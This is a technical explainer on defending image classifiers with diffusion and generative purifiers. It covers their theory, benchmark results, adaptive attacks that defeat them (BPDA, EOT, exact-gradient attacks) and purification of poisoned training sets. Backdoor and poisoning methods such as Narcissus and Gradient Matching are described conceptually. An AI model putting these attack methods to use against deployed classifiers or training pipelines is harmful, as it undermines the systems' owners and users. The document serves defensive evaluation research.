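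Nie and colleagues proved that *D*(*p*ₜ‖*q*ₜ) falls throughout the forward process unless the distributions are already equal. For smooth distributions whose tails fall off fast enough, the rate of change is

d*D*/d*t* = −½ *β*(*t*) ∫ *p*ₜ(*x*) ‖∇log *p*ₜ(*x*) − ∇log *q*ₜ(*x*)‖² d*x*

The right-hand side is never above zero, because *β* is positive and the integral, which averages a squared length, can't be negative. Intuitively, clean and attacked images are shrunk in the same way and given the same kind of noise, which can only hide differences between them.

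Two single images make the effect easy to calculate. Let *d* be the straight-line distance between them over all colour values. After noising, each image becomes a Gaussian cloud with variance 1 − *a* in every direction, and the centres of the clouds are √*a* · *d* apart. The divergence between two such clouds is the squared distance between their centres divided by twice the variance:

*D* = *a* · *d*² / (2(1 − *a*))

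| Share of signal variance kept | Divergence for *d* = 1 | Divergence for *d* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0.9 | 4.5 | 450 |
| *a* = 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 |

If an attack shifts every colour value by 8, and a different photograph differs from the original by 80 in every value, the second distance is ten times the first and the divergence is 100 times as large at every noise level. At *a* = 0.5 in the table, the noise almost hides the small difference, while the large one is still obvious. Adding noise therefore hides small perturbations before it hides the content of the image.

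The theorem holds for any two distributions, though, including photographs of cats and photographs of dogs. With enough noise, they too become indistinguishable, and the reverse process may turn a cat into a convincing dog. Nie and colleagues proved a second result about this cost. If the score has a bounded length, then with high probability the distance between the purified image and the clean original is at most

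‖attack‖ + *C*₁√(1/*a* − 1) + *C*₂ log(1/*a*)

where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are constants. The last two terms grow with the noise. The bound is smallest when *t*\* = 0 and the purifier does nothing, so it accounts for the harm that noise does but not for the benefit. It is also loose. For a CIFAR-10 image scaled to values between −1 and 1, the middle term alone is about 27 at *a* = 0.9 and 95% probability, while an attack that shifts every value by 8 out of 255 has a length of only about 3.5.

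*t*\* therefore has to be chosen by experiment. As *t*\* rose on CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean images fell steadily, while accuracy on attacked images rose and then fell. The best value lay between 0.075 and 0.15, depending on the attack. DiffPure needs no examples of attacks for training, but a defender still has to guess how large the attack will be to choose the best *t*\*.

### What DiffPure achieved

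Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure on 512 images per dataset with AutoAttack, a standard set of automated attacks, and gave it gradients through both the purifier and the classifier. On CIFAR-10, with pixel shifts of up to 8, DiffPure's accuracy was 70.6% under attack and 89.0% on the full set of clean test images. The best adversarially trained classifier of the same design, without extra training data, had 65.2% accuracy under attack. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, with shifts of up to 4, DiffPure's accuracy under attack was 40.9%, compared with 37.9% for the best adversarially trained classifier of the same design.

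DiffPure's advantage was greater for attacks not used in adversarial training. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained against limited colour shifts kept 49.0% accuracy under that kind of attack, but only 4.8% when the attacker moved parts of the image slightly horizontally or vertically. DiffPure kept 70.0% accuracy under the colour attack and 55.0% under the movement attack.

DiffPure also outperformed two GAN-based methods on photographs of celebrities' faces. When the classifier had to detect eyeglasses under BPDA+EOT with shifts of up to 16, its accuracy was 90.6% with DiffPure at *t*\* = 0.5. Accuracy was 10.8% with a search for the nearest generated image, similar to Defense-GAN's, and 75.0% with a network that predicted the generator's input directly. For detecting smiles, accuracy was 59.1% with DiffPure, 3.4% with the search and 40.4% with the network.

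Nie and colleagues acknowledge that DiffPure is too slow for real-time use and can't repair changes to an image's overall colours. The method also works on sound. In *Defending Against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) added noise to recordings of spoken commands and removed it with an audio diffusion model. This worked better than converting the recording into a spectrogram, a picture of its frequencies over time, and purifying that with an image model.

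### Training the reverse process on attacked images

The two-image formula also shows how much of an attack DiffPure may leave behind. For one known pair of images and the CIFAR-10 attack of length 3.5, the divergence at *a* = 0.9 is about 54, far from zero. The divergence between the whole distributions can't exceed the average over such pairs and may be much lower. Still, the theorem guarantees only that the divergence falls. Any that remains matters because DiffPure's reverse process has learned to start from noised clean images.

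Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, argue that this mismatch weakens DiffPure, and that adding more noise to reduce it destroys too much of the picture. Their adversarial diffusion bridge model trains the reverse process to start from noised attacked images and end at clean ones. During training they know both the clean image *x*₀ and the perturbation *δ* that the attack adds. At each time *t* they give the network

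√*a*ₜ · *x*₀ + √(1 − *a*ₜ) · *z* + *c*ₜ · *δ*

where *a*ₜ is the share of signal variance kept at time *t*, and the weight of the perturbation is

*c*ₜ = *a*_T(1 − *a*ₜ) / (√*a*ₜ(1 − *a*_T))

Here *T* is the time at which the reverse process starts. At *t* = *T* the weight is √*a*_T, so the network receives exactly what the forward process produces from an attacked image. At *t* = 0 the weight is zero and only the clean image remains. With *a*_T = 0.9, the weight starts at 0.95 and has fallen to 0.46 by the time *a*ₜ reaches 0.95. The network learns to predict the noise plus a suitable multiple of the perturbation, so that removing its prediction removes both. The defender doesn't need to know *δ* to purify a new image, because Li and colleagues chose the weights so that *δ* drops out of the reverse steps.

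ADBM's training formula is close enough to the ordinary one to allow fine-tuning of an existing diffusion model. On CIFAR-10, ADBM's accuracy was on average 4.4 percentage points higher than DiffPure's under a stronger attack than Nie and colleagues had used, and similar on clean images. The drawback is that the purifier now depends on examples of attacks. In the reported experiments, ADBM still did much better than adversarial training against kinds of attack that were not used in training.

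### Putting the noise where the attack is

DiffPure adds equally strong noise everywhere, while *MANI-Pure* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) varies the strength of the noise. A Fourier transform splits an image into patterns of different frequencies, with broad shapes at low frequencies and fine detail and texture at high ones. Huang and colleagues found that common attacks make most of their changes at high frequencies, where natural images have little content.

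The method divides the frequencies of the input image into bands and measures the average strength *M* of each band. It gives each band a weight of roughly 1/*M*^*γ*, where *γ* controls how strongly the method favours weak bands. It then converts the weights back into a map of the image and multiplies the noise at each pixel by the map's value. During the reverse process, a second component repeatedly restores the strength of the low frequencies from the input and takes the high frequencies from the generated image. It also stops the positions of the broad patterns from drifting far from those in the input.

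With CLIP, a large model that can classify images from a written list of labels, MANI-Pure kept 92.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with shifts of up to 8. On clean images it reached 94.1%, close to the undefended model's 94.7%. On ImageNet, accuracy was 68.9% under attack with shifts of up to 4, and 73.1% on clean images.

These results are stronger evidence about accuracy on clean images than about robustness to attacks. In the same CIFAR-10 test, AutoAttack lowered DiffPure's accuracy only from 86.5% to 85.4%, compared with a drop from 89.0% to 70.6% in Nie and colleagues' test. The classifiers differ, but the attack reduced undefended CLIP's accuracy to 0%, so it probably made poor use of the purifier's gradients. An attacker who knows the method could also put the changes into low frequencies, which the second component is designed to preserve.

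### More noise, with a pull back towards the input

*NADD* (Noise-Amplified Diffusion Defense) takes the opposite approach and accepts the risk of losing the picture. Its forward process adds noise without shrinking the image, with a standard deviation of 16 in its main CIFAR-10 setting. This is equivalent to keeping a share *a* = 1/(1 + 16²), about 0.4%, of the signal variance. For the attack of length 3.5, the divergence drops from about 54 to 0.02. For a difference ten times as large, it drops to about 2, so most of the picture is lost too.

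The reverse process uses the input as a guide to recover the image. The program picks a random target at a small distance from the input, between a minimum *κ*min and a maximum *κ*max. The minimum should keep the result from copying the attack, and the maximum should keep the image recognisable. Each reverse step is a weighted average of the diffusion model's step and a step towards this target. The weight on the target shrinks as the noise decreases, and below a set noise level the remaining steps use only the diffusion model. NADD also adds extra noise during the reverse steps.

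The pull towards the input can bring the attack back. When it continued to the end of the reverse process, the model reconstructed the perturbation, so accuracy under attack was close to zero. Stopping the pull at a noise level between 0.4 and 0.6 worked much better, although stopping it earlier in the process lowered accuracy on clean images. Starting with heavy noise therefore doesn't eliminate the trade-off between removing the attack and preserving the image's content, which now depends partly on when the pull stops. The accompanying theorem limits how far the corrected image can be from the input, but an image close to an attacked input may still contain the attack.

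On ImageNet, NADD kept 44.2% accuracy under AutoAttack with shifts of up to 4 and reached 76.2% on clean images, compared with 38.7% and 71.5% for DiffPure. NADD is also faster because it uses a newer diffusion model that needs fewer steps. Purifying one ImageNet picture on an H100, a high-end AI processor, took 1.08 seconds with NADD and 4.13 seconds with DiffPure.

For CIFAR-10, *NADD* reports results for three attacks, all with shifts of up to 8 and the same type of classifier. PGD+EOT refines the attack over 200 small gradient steps, averaging over 20 random runs of the purifier at each step. Some figures for the older methods are lower than those first published.

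| Purifier | Clean images | BPDA+EOT | AutoAttack | PGD+EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based Langevin steps | 85.7% | 66.9% | 59.5% | 33.5% |
| DiffPure | 90.1% | 81.5% | 63.1% | 46.8% |
| NADD | 90.2% | 85.2% | 71.1% | 59.5% |

The best adversarially trained classifier in the comparison had lower accuracy than NADD under AutoAttack (63.4%) but higher accuracy than NADD under PGD+EOT (66.0%). DiffPure's accuracy varies by 35 percentage points across the three attacks, more than the gap between the best and worst purifiers under any single attack.

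## How much protection does image purification give against an informed attacker?

Robust accuracy is measured under a particular attack, and a better attack can only lower it. A high figure may therefore mean that the purifier is strong or that the attack was weak. Early image purifiers often looked strong because the test attacks could not compute useful gradients through them.

### Getting a gradient through a purifier

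Most white-box attacks on images are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker defines a loss *L*, a number that is high when the classifier is wrong, and raises it in small steps:

*x*ₖ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₖ + *α* · sign(∇*L*(*x*ₖ)))

The gradient ∇*L* shows whether increasing each colour value would raise or lower the loss. The attacker moves every value by *α*, often 2 on the scale of 0 to 255, in the direction that raises the loss. The operation Π then brings any value that has moved too far from the original back to the limit, usually 8 on CIFAR-10. When a purifier *T* processes the image before the classifier *f*, the loss depends on *f*(*T*(*x*)), so the attacker needs a gradient through both *T* and *f*.

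Purifiers make gradient-based attacks difficult in different ways. JPEG compression rounds numbers, so a tiny change to the input usually leaves the output the same and the gradient is zero. Langevin and diffusion purifiers have usable gradients, but the standard way of computing them keeps every intermediate step in memory. Random purifiers give a different gradient on each run. When an attack fails because it follows a useless gradient, the measured accuracy is high even if a small perturbation exists that would succeed. Researchers call this gradient masking.

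In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested Hyperprior, a neural network that compresses and reconstructs images, as a purifier. With it, an ImageNet classifier scored 78.7% on clean images and 78.8% under a PGD attack with shifts of up to 4. Replacing the purifier's gradient with random numbers made almost no difference to the attack, so the real gradient had been no more useful than noise. When they trained a second network to imitate Hyperprior and used its gradient instead, accuracy fell to 1.0%.

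This last attack is an example of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real purifier to get the classifier's output, but computes the gradient as if the purifier were a simpler function. The simplest choice is the identity, *T*(*x*) = *x*. For random purifiers, attackers add expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over several runs, often 20, to find a direction that works for most random draws.

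*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) applied both tools to web-shop pages that AI agents read as images. Against an attacker who did not know about the defence, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added random noise. When the attacker used BPDA against JPEG and averaged over two draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 8.3% and 12.1% respectively. The test covered only 60 pages, but the drop is much larger than the statistical uncertainty.

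An attacker can approximate the gradient of JPEG compression or blurring by assuming that *T*(*x*) = *x*, because the output stays close to the input. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that this approximation fails for diffusion purifiers, which substantially change even clean images. The attacker can instead compute the exact gradient by saving the image and the noise at each step, then recomputing the steps one at a time while working backwards. This technique, called checkpointing, takes about twice as long but needs no extra processor memory for purifiers with more steps.

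In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) computed exact gradients through the energy-based purifier from *Stochastic Security*, which Hill had helped to develop. This purifier takes 1,500 Langevin steps, and ordinary gradient computation ran out of memory after 150. A version with a smoother energy function had 49.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under BPDA with EOT, and 6.1% when the attack used exact gradients.

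### DiffPure under successive attacks

Researchers have retested DiffPure most often, mainly on CIFAR-10 with shifts of up to 8. Nie and colleagues obtained the original figure of 70.64% by computing gradients with the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation backwards through the purification process. These gradients are exact in theory, but in practice their accuracy depends on that of a numerical solver.

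In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) computed gradients through a shortened purifier that removed the same total noise in fewer steps. This gradient is also approximate, but it made the attack far stronger. Under PGD with EOT, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with the shortened purifier's gradients. A guided version of DiffPure fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06%, and DISCO, a non-diffusion purifier, fell from 47.18% to 0%.

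Li and colleagues used exact gradients when they compared DiffPure with ADBM, their purifier trained on attacked images. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) went further in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* and told the attacker which random numbers the purifier would draw. They used DiffPure's procedure with a smaller diffusion network. Liu and Wei (2025) report that study's result as 16.8% in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*.

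| Test | How the attack worked | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack with adjoint gradients | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD with EOT, 200 steps, 20 draws per step, gradients through a shortened purifier | 46.84% |
| Li and colleagues | PGD with EOT, 200 steps, 20 draws per step, exact gradients | 45.83% |
| Du and colleagues | PGD with adaptive step size and EOT, 100 steps, 20 draws per step, exact gradients, scored over 50 runs | 42.75% |
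| Liu and colleagues | Attacker knows the random draws | 16.8% |

These figures are not directly comparable, because the diffusion networks, test images and scoring differ, and the attacker in the last row has information that the others lack. Li and colleagues ran several attacks on the same version of DiffPure, which allows a fairer comparison. Its accuracy was 81.40% under BPDA, 71.29% under Nie and colleagues' attack, 51.13% under Lee and Kim's and 45.83% under their own. Doubling the number of steps or random draws did not lower accuracy further, which suggests that this type of attack had reached its limit.

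The stronger tests reverse the original comparison with adversarial training, as *NADD*'s results under PGD with EOT showed. On ImageNet, with shifts of up to 4, Du and colleagues measured 22% for DiffPure, little more than half the original figure, but they tested only 100 images. DiffPure held up better when the limit applied to the perturbation's total length instead of each colour value. It kept 77.65% on CIFAR-10 with a maximum length of 0.5 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

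A test of a random purifier can also overstate an attack's strength. If the tester stops at the first run that gives a wrong answer, an image that the system usually classifies correctly counts as a successful attack. Du and colleagues avoided this by saving each attacked image and purifying it 50 more times. With this scoring, DiffPure's accuracy under an earlier attack, DiffAttack, was 61.57%, compared with the published 46.88%. Under their own attack, the extra runs lowered accuracy slightly, from 45.69% to 42.75%, because images misclassified in most runs were now consistently counted as wrong.

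All these attacks limit how much each colour value or the whole image can change. DiffBreak, an attack from 2025, is instead designed to keep the image looking similar to the original, and it makes its changes at low frequencies, which diffusion models have more trouble removing. In a test reported in *TARO* (2026), it cut the accuracy of DiffPure, run with a newer diffusion model, to 0.0% on CIFAR-10. This result isn't comparable with those in the table because DiffBreak doesn't keep to the same limit, but real attackers don't have to either.

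### What happens when the attacker knows the noise

Liu and colleagues tested whether DiffPure works because the added noise drowns out the perturbation, as Nie and colleagues' theorem suggests, or because the process is unpredictable. They compared a version that adds random noise in both the forward and reverse processes with one that adds it only in the forward process and then removes it deterministically.

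When the attacker knew the forward noise in advance, the version with a deterministic reverse process lost almost all its robustness. The version with a random reverse process kept much of its robustness until the attacker also knew the reverse noise. The noise was as strong as before in both cases. If the forward noise protected mainly by hiding the attack, both versions should have stayed fairly robust when the attacker knew it, so most of the protection must have come from the attacker's inability to predict the noise.

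Liu and Wei ran a similar test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The purifier kept 71.9% accuracy under PGD without averaging and 59.3% with EOT over 15 draws. When they used the same random numbers for the attack and the test, accuracy fell to 23.7%. The drop from 59.3% to 23.7% is the fairest measure of what knowing the noise adds to the attack, since part of the larger drop from 71.9% comes from the lack of averaging.

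They explain the difference by the direction of the attack. Suppose that an image is misclassified once it has moved a distance *γ* in the most harmful direction, and that movement at right angles to it has no effect. If the attack has length *ε*, and *ρ* is the cosine of the angle between its direction and the most harmful one, it succeeds only when

*ρε* > *γ*

The most harmful direction differs between random draws. Perturbations that Liu and Wei computed for two different draws had an average cosine of only 0.08. Averaging with EOT raised the cosine with the best attack for a given draw to 0.17, so most of an EOT attack's limited perturbation is still in directions that do little harm.

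The assumption was checked on an ordinary classifier by gradually turning random perturbations towards the harmful direction while keeping their length constant. For most images, accuracy dropped abruptly at a certain angle, as the formula predicts.

### Purified images end up farther from the originals

Liu and Wei also found that purification moved attacked images further from the clean ones, on average. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values between 0 and 1, the average straight-line distance (ℓ2) from the clean image was 1.077 before purification and 3.641 after it. The largest change to any single colour value grew from 0.031 to 0.316. A measure of visual similarity, where 1 means identical, fell from 0.965 to 0.796. The distance also grew on ImageNet and in versions of the purifier with less randomness.

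The attack caused little of this increase, since purification also moved images with random noise of the same size further from the originals, from a distance of 1.004 to 3.598. The purifier brought images closer to the originals only when the added noise was very large. With random shifts of up to 128 out of 255, the distance fell from about 16.1 to 9.3.

An image can be far from the original and still be a plausible picture of the same thing, so Liu and Wei next compared whole distributions. They used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of the features that a neural network extracts from two sets of images. Purification brought attacked images closer to clean ones by this measure, but a lower FID did not reliably mean greater robustness. For a version that skips the forward noise, lengthening purification from 20 to 150 steps moved the images further from clean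 ones, raising the FID from 0.150 to 0.201, yet accuracy against an attacker who knew the random numbers rose from 3.5% to 43.0%.

This is consistent with Nie and colleagues' theorem, but it weakens the inference that a purifier is more robust the more closely its outputs match the clean distribution.

### Compression of the neighbourhood

According to Liu and Wei, robustness tracks how much the purifier shrinks the differences between neighbouring images. They started with slightly altered copies of one image, at an average distance of 1.004 from their centre. When they purified all the copies with the same random numbers, the distance shrank to 0.241. When they purified one unaltered image with many different sets of random numbers, the results spread out to a distance of 3.282. The random numbers therefore determine where a purified image ends up.

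The compression rate measures this shrinkage. For a clean image *x*₀, a perturbation *η* and a purifier *T*_ξ with fixed random numbers *ξ*, it is

CR = ‖*T*_ξ(*x*₀ + *η*) − *T*_ξ(*x*₀)‖ / ‖*η*‖

A rate of 1 leaves the perturbation at full size, and a rate of 0 removes it. The comparison is with the purified clean image, *T*_ξ(*x*₀), not with *x*₀. Liu and Wei estimate the average rate using small random perturbations, so they need no gradients.

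To predict accuracy behind the purifier, they first measure how large an attack the classifier alone can withstand on each image. A rate of 0.231 shrinks an attack of size 8 to about 1.8, so accuracy behind the purifier should roughly equal the share of images on which the classifier alone withstands an attack of size 1.8. They measure this on purified clean images because the classifier receives purified images.

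| Version of the purifier | Compression rate | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy, known noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forward and reverse process | 0.231 | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| Reverse process only | 0.195 | 40.9% | 34.9% |
| Random forward, deterministic reverse process | 0.281 | 10.6% | 10.9% |

The predictions rank the three versions correctly, though one is off by 6 percentage points. Some error is likely because accuracy changes steeply at rates near 0.2 and because the purifier shrinks some perturbations more than others. An attacker will look for the perturbations it shrinks least.

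The shrinkage comes almost entirely from the reverse process. In the forward process, two neighbouring images receive the same noise, which cancels out when they are subtracted. The reverse process follows the score towards more probable images. In a Gaussian distribution with variance *σ*² in some direction, a step of size *h* along the score multiplies differences in that direction by 1 − *h*/*σ*². With *h* = 0.001, the factor is 0.999 where the variance is 1, but 0.9 where it is 0.01. After 20 steps, 98% of a difference remains where the variance is 1, but only 12% where it is 0.01.

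Natural images vary a lot along the manifold and very little away from it. The purifier therefore removes most of a perturbation's component away from the manifold and keeps most of its component along it, much as a geometric projection would. But while projection onto the axis returned the point (4, 1) to the clean point (4, 0), a diffusion purifier moves both points close to a third point, which changes with each random draw. The defence works if the classifier gives the right label at that third point.

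Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by adding random changes to images and recording how the output of several purifiers responded at each pixel. The purifiers seldom restored a pixel's original value. At many pixels, they shifted the output in the same direction whether the input had gone up or down.

The purifier's training data matter because the purifier moves images toward the distribution it was trained on. Du and colleagues protected a CIFAR-10 classifier with a diffusion model trained on pictures of food. The classifier kept 82.75% accuracy on clean images but fell to 7.65% under attack. With the same type of purifier trained on CIFAR-10, its accuracy under attack was 35.48%.

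### Does an unpredictable purifier count as robust?

Liu and Wei call the accuracy that remains with known noise the "bona fide" robustness and attribute the rest to gradient masking. But an attacker normally has to submit an image before the purifier draws its random numbers, and an image that defeats one draw often fails against the next. When Liu and Wei computed attacks for one draw and tested them on another, accuracy was 77.4%. Unpredictability hinders such an attacker, so a test with known noise does not measure the risk to a deployed system.

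The two kinds of test can be read as limits on the risk. An attacker who must choose one perturbation for all draws can't do better on average than one who can choose the best perturbation for each known draw:

min over *δ* of P(correct) ≥ average over *ξ* of [min over *δ* of correct]

Here *δ* is the perturbation, P is the probability over random draws, and "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Accuracy against the best possible attacker who doesn't know the draw therefore lies between the two results, which are about 24% and 59% for Liu and Wei's purifier. The upper figure could fall if someone finds a better way to attack many draws at once. The lower figure is an estimate, because PGD may not find the best attack for each draw.

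The lower figure applies if the attacker can predict the random numbers, for example because the software uses the same seed for every image. Liu and colleagues say their test is realistic when the attacker knows the seed. An attacker who can submit an image repeatedly also benefits from randomness. If the system misclassifies an image on 30% of draws, the chance of at least one error in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. A defender can prevent this by averaging many runs, but each answer then takes more computation, and EOT attacks are designed to defeat that average.

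*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) instead attributes most of the protection to the denoising itself. In its test, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 88% with fresh noise and 67% with the same noise every time, but alternating between three noise patterns was as robust as using fresh noise. However, 88% is far above the accuracy under later attacks on CIFAR-10, so the attack in this test was probably too weak to show how much the denoising could withstand.

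Tests with known noise can help improve purifiers even if they overstate the risk in deployment. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned diffusion models on attacked images to strengthen the denoising itself. This raised accuracy with known noise and also raised DiffPure's accuracy under PGD with EOT (200 steps, 20 draws) from 48.93% to 55.76%.

### Image compressors as purifiers

The purifiers in *Keep It Real* compress images in the sense that JPEG does, by encoding them with fewer bits and then reconstructing them. This discards fine detail and may remove the attack too. The purifiers are deterministic, so any robustness they have cannot come from unpredictable noise.

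Räber and colleagues found that the compressors with the most realistic reconstructions were the hardest to attack. One of them, CRDR, has an adjustable realism setting. At high realism, it fills in plausible detail, such as leaf texture, instead of leaving a blur. Under a 400-step attack with shifts of up to 4, accuracy on ImageNet was 7.7% at low realism and 19.2% at high realism. Clean accuracy was also higher at high realism (62.0% compared with 46.1%), but this explains only part of the gap, because the high-realism version kept 31% of its clean accuracy under attack, while the low-realism version kept 17%.

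The measured protection depends heavily on the number of attack steps. With 10 steps, as in most of the paper's experiments, the high-realism version kept 36.1%. The paper's main comparisons therefore make these purifiers look about twice as strong as they are under a longer attack. Adding CRDR to 11 already robust classifiers lowered the accuracy of every one.

Räber and colleagues conclude that purifiers should match the distribution of natural images, whereas Liu and Wei found that closeness to this distribution did not predict robustness. Both results can hold, because a purifier must produce realistic images, on which the classifier works well, and also shrink the differences between nearby images, so that attacked and clean images stay close together. Liu and Wei compared versions that were already fairly realistic but differed in how much they shrank these differences.

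### Attacks that transfer between purifiers

Wang and colleagues tested whether a defender gains security by keeping the choice of purifier secret. They prepared attacks on a diffusion purifier with only three denoising steps, so that gradients take little computation, and used them unchanged on eight other purifiers, including blurring, JPEG and several diffusion methods. All the purifiers protected the same ImageNet classifier, which the attacker knew. The test used 500 images that every system classified correctly before the attack.

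With shifts of up to 4, the attacks caused a wrong answer on 79.5% of images on average across the eight purifiers, with rates ranging from 58.0% to 96.2%. The rate for DiffPure was 63.6%, compared with only 6.0% under a standard PGD attack on the classifier alone. The attacker never saw the target purifier or its random draws, so this is direct evidence that a diffusion purifier can fail often even when the attacker doesn't know the noise.

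How well the attacks transferred depended on the purifier used to prepare them. Attacks prepared on a simple blur filter fooled DiffPure on only 7.4% of images, probably because they relied on changes that a diffusion model removes. Switching at random between purifiers, as MagNet did with its autoencoders, gives little protection if one attack works on most of them. The experiment does not show how well the attacks would transfer if the defender also kept the classifier secret.

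## How are poisoned training images purified before training?

An attacker who poisons training data has to finish the poison before the defender collects the data, whereas one who targets a deployed classifier can keep trying. The defender can choose a purifier after collecting the data, run it once on each image and keep the result, so the attacker gets no feedback and never learns the purifier's random numbers. The attacker can still guess which purifier the defender will use and design the poison to survive it.

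Randomness in the purifier probably protects less in training than in deployment, because each poisoned image gets its own random draw and the attacker only needs enough of these images to keep some effect. The drawback is also different, because the defender has to purify the whole dataset even if only 1% of it is poisoned, and the classifier then can't learn from any detail removed from the clean images.

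### Small changes under correct labels

The first image backdoor attacks changed the labels of the poisoned images, which anyone checking the data can notice. Later attacks keep every label correct and typically shift each colour value by no more than 8 or 16 out of 255.

Narcissus is a backdoor attack of this kind. The attacker computes one faint, image-sized pattern that a classifier treats as highly typical of a chosen class, such as birds, and adds it to some real pictures of birds. A classifier trained on these pictures learns to rely on the pattern, so adding it to a picture of a truck makes the classifier classify the truck as a bird.

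Gradient Matching needs no trigger. Its goal is to get one particular image, the target, misclassified. Training changes a classifier's weights according to the gradient of its loss *L*, so the attacker looks for small perturbations *δ*ᵢ that make

Σᵢ ∇*L*(*x*ᵢ + *δ*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) point in the same direction as ∇*L*(*x*_target, *y*_wrong)

The left side is the gradient from the poisoned images with their correct labels *y*ᵢ. The right side is the gradient the target would produce if it were in the dataset with the wrong label. When the two gradients point in the same direction, training on the poisoned images changes the weights much as training on the mislabelled target would.

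In Bullseye Polytope, the attacker alters images of one class until the features that a network extracts from them surround those of the target image. A classifier that learns to label the altered images correctly will tend to put the target in their class too.

### PureGen

*PureGen* (Bhat, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) purifies the training set with the two kinds of generative model that others had used on attacked images. The defender first trains an energy-based model or a diffusion model on separate images, which for CIFAR-10 were 70,000 pictures from ImageNet. The defender then runs each training image through 150 Langevin steps of the energy-based model, or adds noise for 75 steps and removes it with the diffusion model for another 75. The defender trains the classifier as usual on the purified images and does not purify its inputs after deployment.

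If the Langevin run is short enough, an image of a horse stays among the low-energy images of horses and loses mainly unnatural detail. Bhat and colleagues found that after about 150 Langevin steps or 75 diffusion steps, a purified image was closer to the clean original than to the poisoned version it had started from.

Training the diffusion model on only the first 250 of the usual 1,000 noise levels left it unable to generate realistic images from pure noise, but made it better at repairing existing ones. Against a Narcissus pattern of strength 16, with 100 purification steps, this lowered the attack's success rate from 7.0% to 5.6% and raised clean accuracy from 89.0% to 90.6%.

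In the main CIFAR-10 tests, Gradient Matching and Narcissus each altered 500 training images, or 1% of the dataset. Bullseye Polytope poisoned a smaller dataset used to fine-tune an existing classifier. For Gradient Matching and Bullseye Polytope, which use no trigger, poison success is the share of training runs (100 and 50, respectively) in which the target received the attacker's label. For Narcissus, it is the share of test images from other classes that the classifier assigns to the attacker's class when the trigger is added, averaged over ten choices of the attacker's class. Each cell gives poison success, then accuracy on clean images.

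| Defence | Gradient Matching | Narcissus | Bullseye Polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44%, 94.8% | 44.0%, 94.9% | 46%, 89.8% |
| JPEG compression | 0%, 90.0% | 1.8%, 92.9% | 0%, 90.4% |
| PureGen, energy-based | 1%, 93.0% | 1.4%, 92.9% | 0%, 87.5% |
| PureGen, diffusion | 0%, 90.9% | 1.6%, 91.0% | 0%, 91.5% |

Narcissus's remaining success rate is close to what ordinary mistakes would produce. A classifier that misclassifies 7% of images, with errors spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, would put about 0.8% of images in the attacker's class even without poison.

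JPEG compression did almost as well with very little computation, so the argument for PureGen depends on harder tests. On CINIC-10, a larger dataset with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, Narcissus succeeded on 62.1% of images when no defence was used. That rate fell to 18.9% with JPEG, 7.7% with the energy-based model and 4.8% with the diffusion model. For the worst-protected class, the rates were 92.1% with JPEG and 7.7% with the diffusion model. However, Bhat and colleagues reused the JPEG setting from CIFAR-10 to save computing time, and stronger compression might have narrowed the gap. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs with more classes, the diffusion model stopped Gradient Matching completely but cut clean accuracy from 65.2% to 50.5%. With the energy-based model, 2% of the attacks succeeded and clean accuracy was 63.3%.

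PureGen was much less effective against stronger poisons. In a test with a different classifier, the Narcissus pattern was added to every image of one CIFAR-10 class, which made up 10% of the training set. At strength 8, poison success was 96.3% without a defence, 52.5% with the energy-based model and 6.4% with the diffusion model. At strength 16, where the pattern starts to become visible, the figures were 99.4%, 77.5% and 69.4%. Alternating repeatedly between the two models at strength 16 lowered poison success only to 53.8%.

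On a TPU v3, one of Google's AI processors, purifying CIFAR-10 took 923 seconds with the energy-based model and 4,181 seconds with the diffusion model. Training one classifier took about 3,690 seconds, so diffusion purification more than doubled the total time for a single classifier. A defender who trains many classifiers on the same data has to purify it only once, but also has to train the generative model.

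The generative model's own training data may also be poisoned. Bhat and colleagues tested this by adding Narcissus patterns of strength 16 to all the classes it learned from. With the diffusion model, poison success was still only 2.9% under an attack of the same strength. With the energy-based model, it rose from 8.7% to 17.7%, probably because the model had learned to treat the patterns as natural.

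PureGen's models still blocked Narcissus when trained on pictures of flowers or faces, although clean accuracy fell, especially with the diffusion model. Du and colleagues, by contrast, found that a purifier trained on pictures of food gave a CIFAR-10 classifier almost no protection. Their attacker computed gradients through the purifier, whereas Bhat and colleagues took their attacks from earlier work that did not consider PureGen. The PureGen results therefore measure protection against an attacker who doesn't expect purification.

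### PureVQ-GAN

*PureVQ-GAN* uses a single pass through a codebook, a learned list of 512 vectors, instead of the many small steps. An encoder network turns a CIFAR-10 image into an 8 × 8 grid with a vector at each position. Each vector is replaced with the nearest one in the codebook, and a decoder network rebuilds the image from these codebook vectors. During the purifier's training, a discriminator, as in a GAN, helps the decoder learn to produce realistic images. Without the discriminator, the purifier still removed the poisons, but the images were blurry and the classifier became less accurate.

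Choosing one of 512 vectors takes 9 bits, so the 64 positions together carry 576 bits. The original image has 3,072 colour values of 8 bits each, or 24,576 bits, so the decoder can't receive most of the fine detail where these poisons are hidden.

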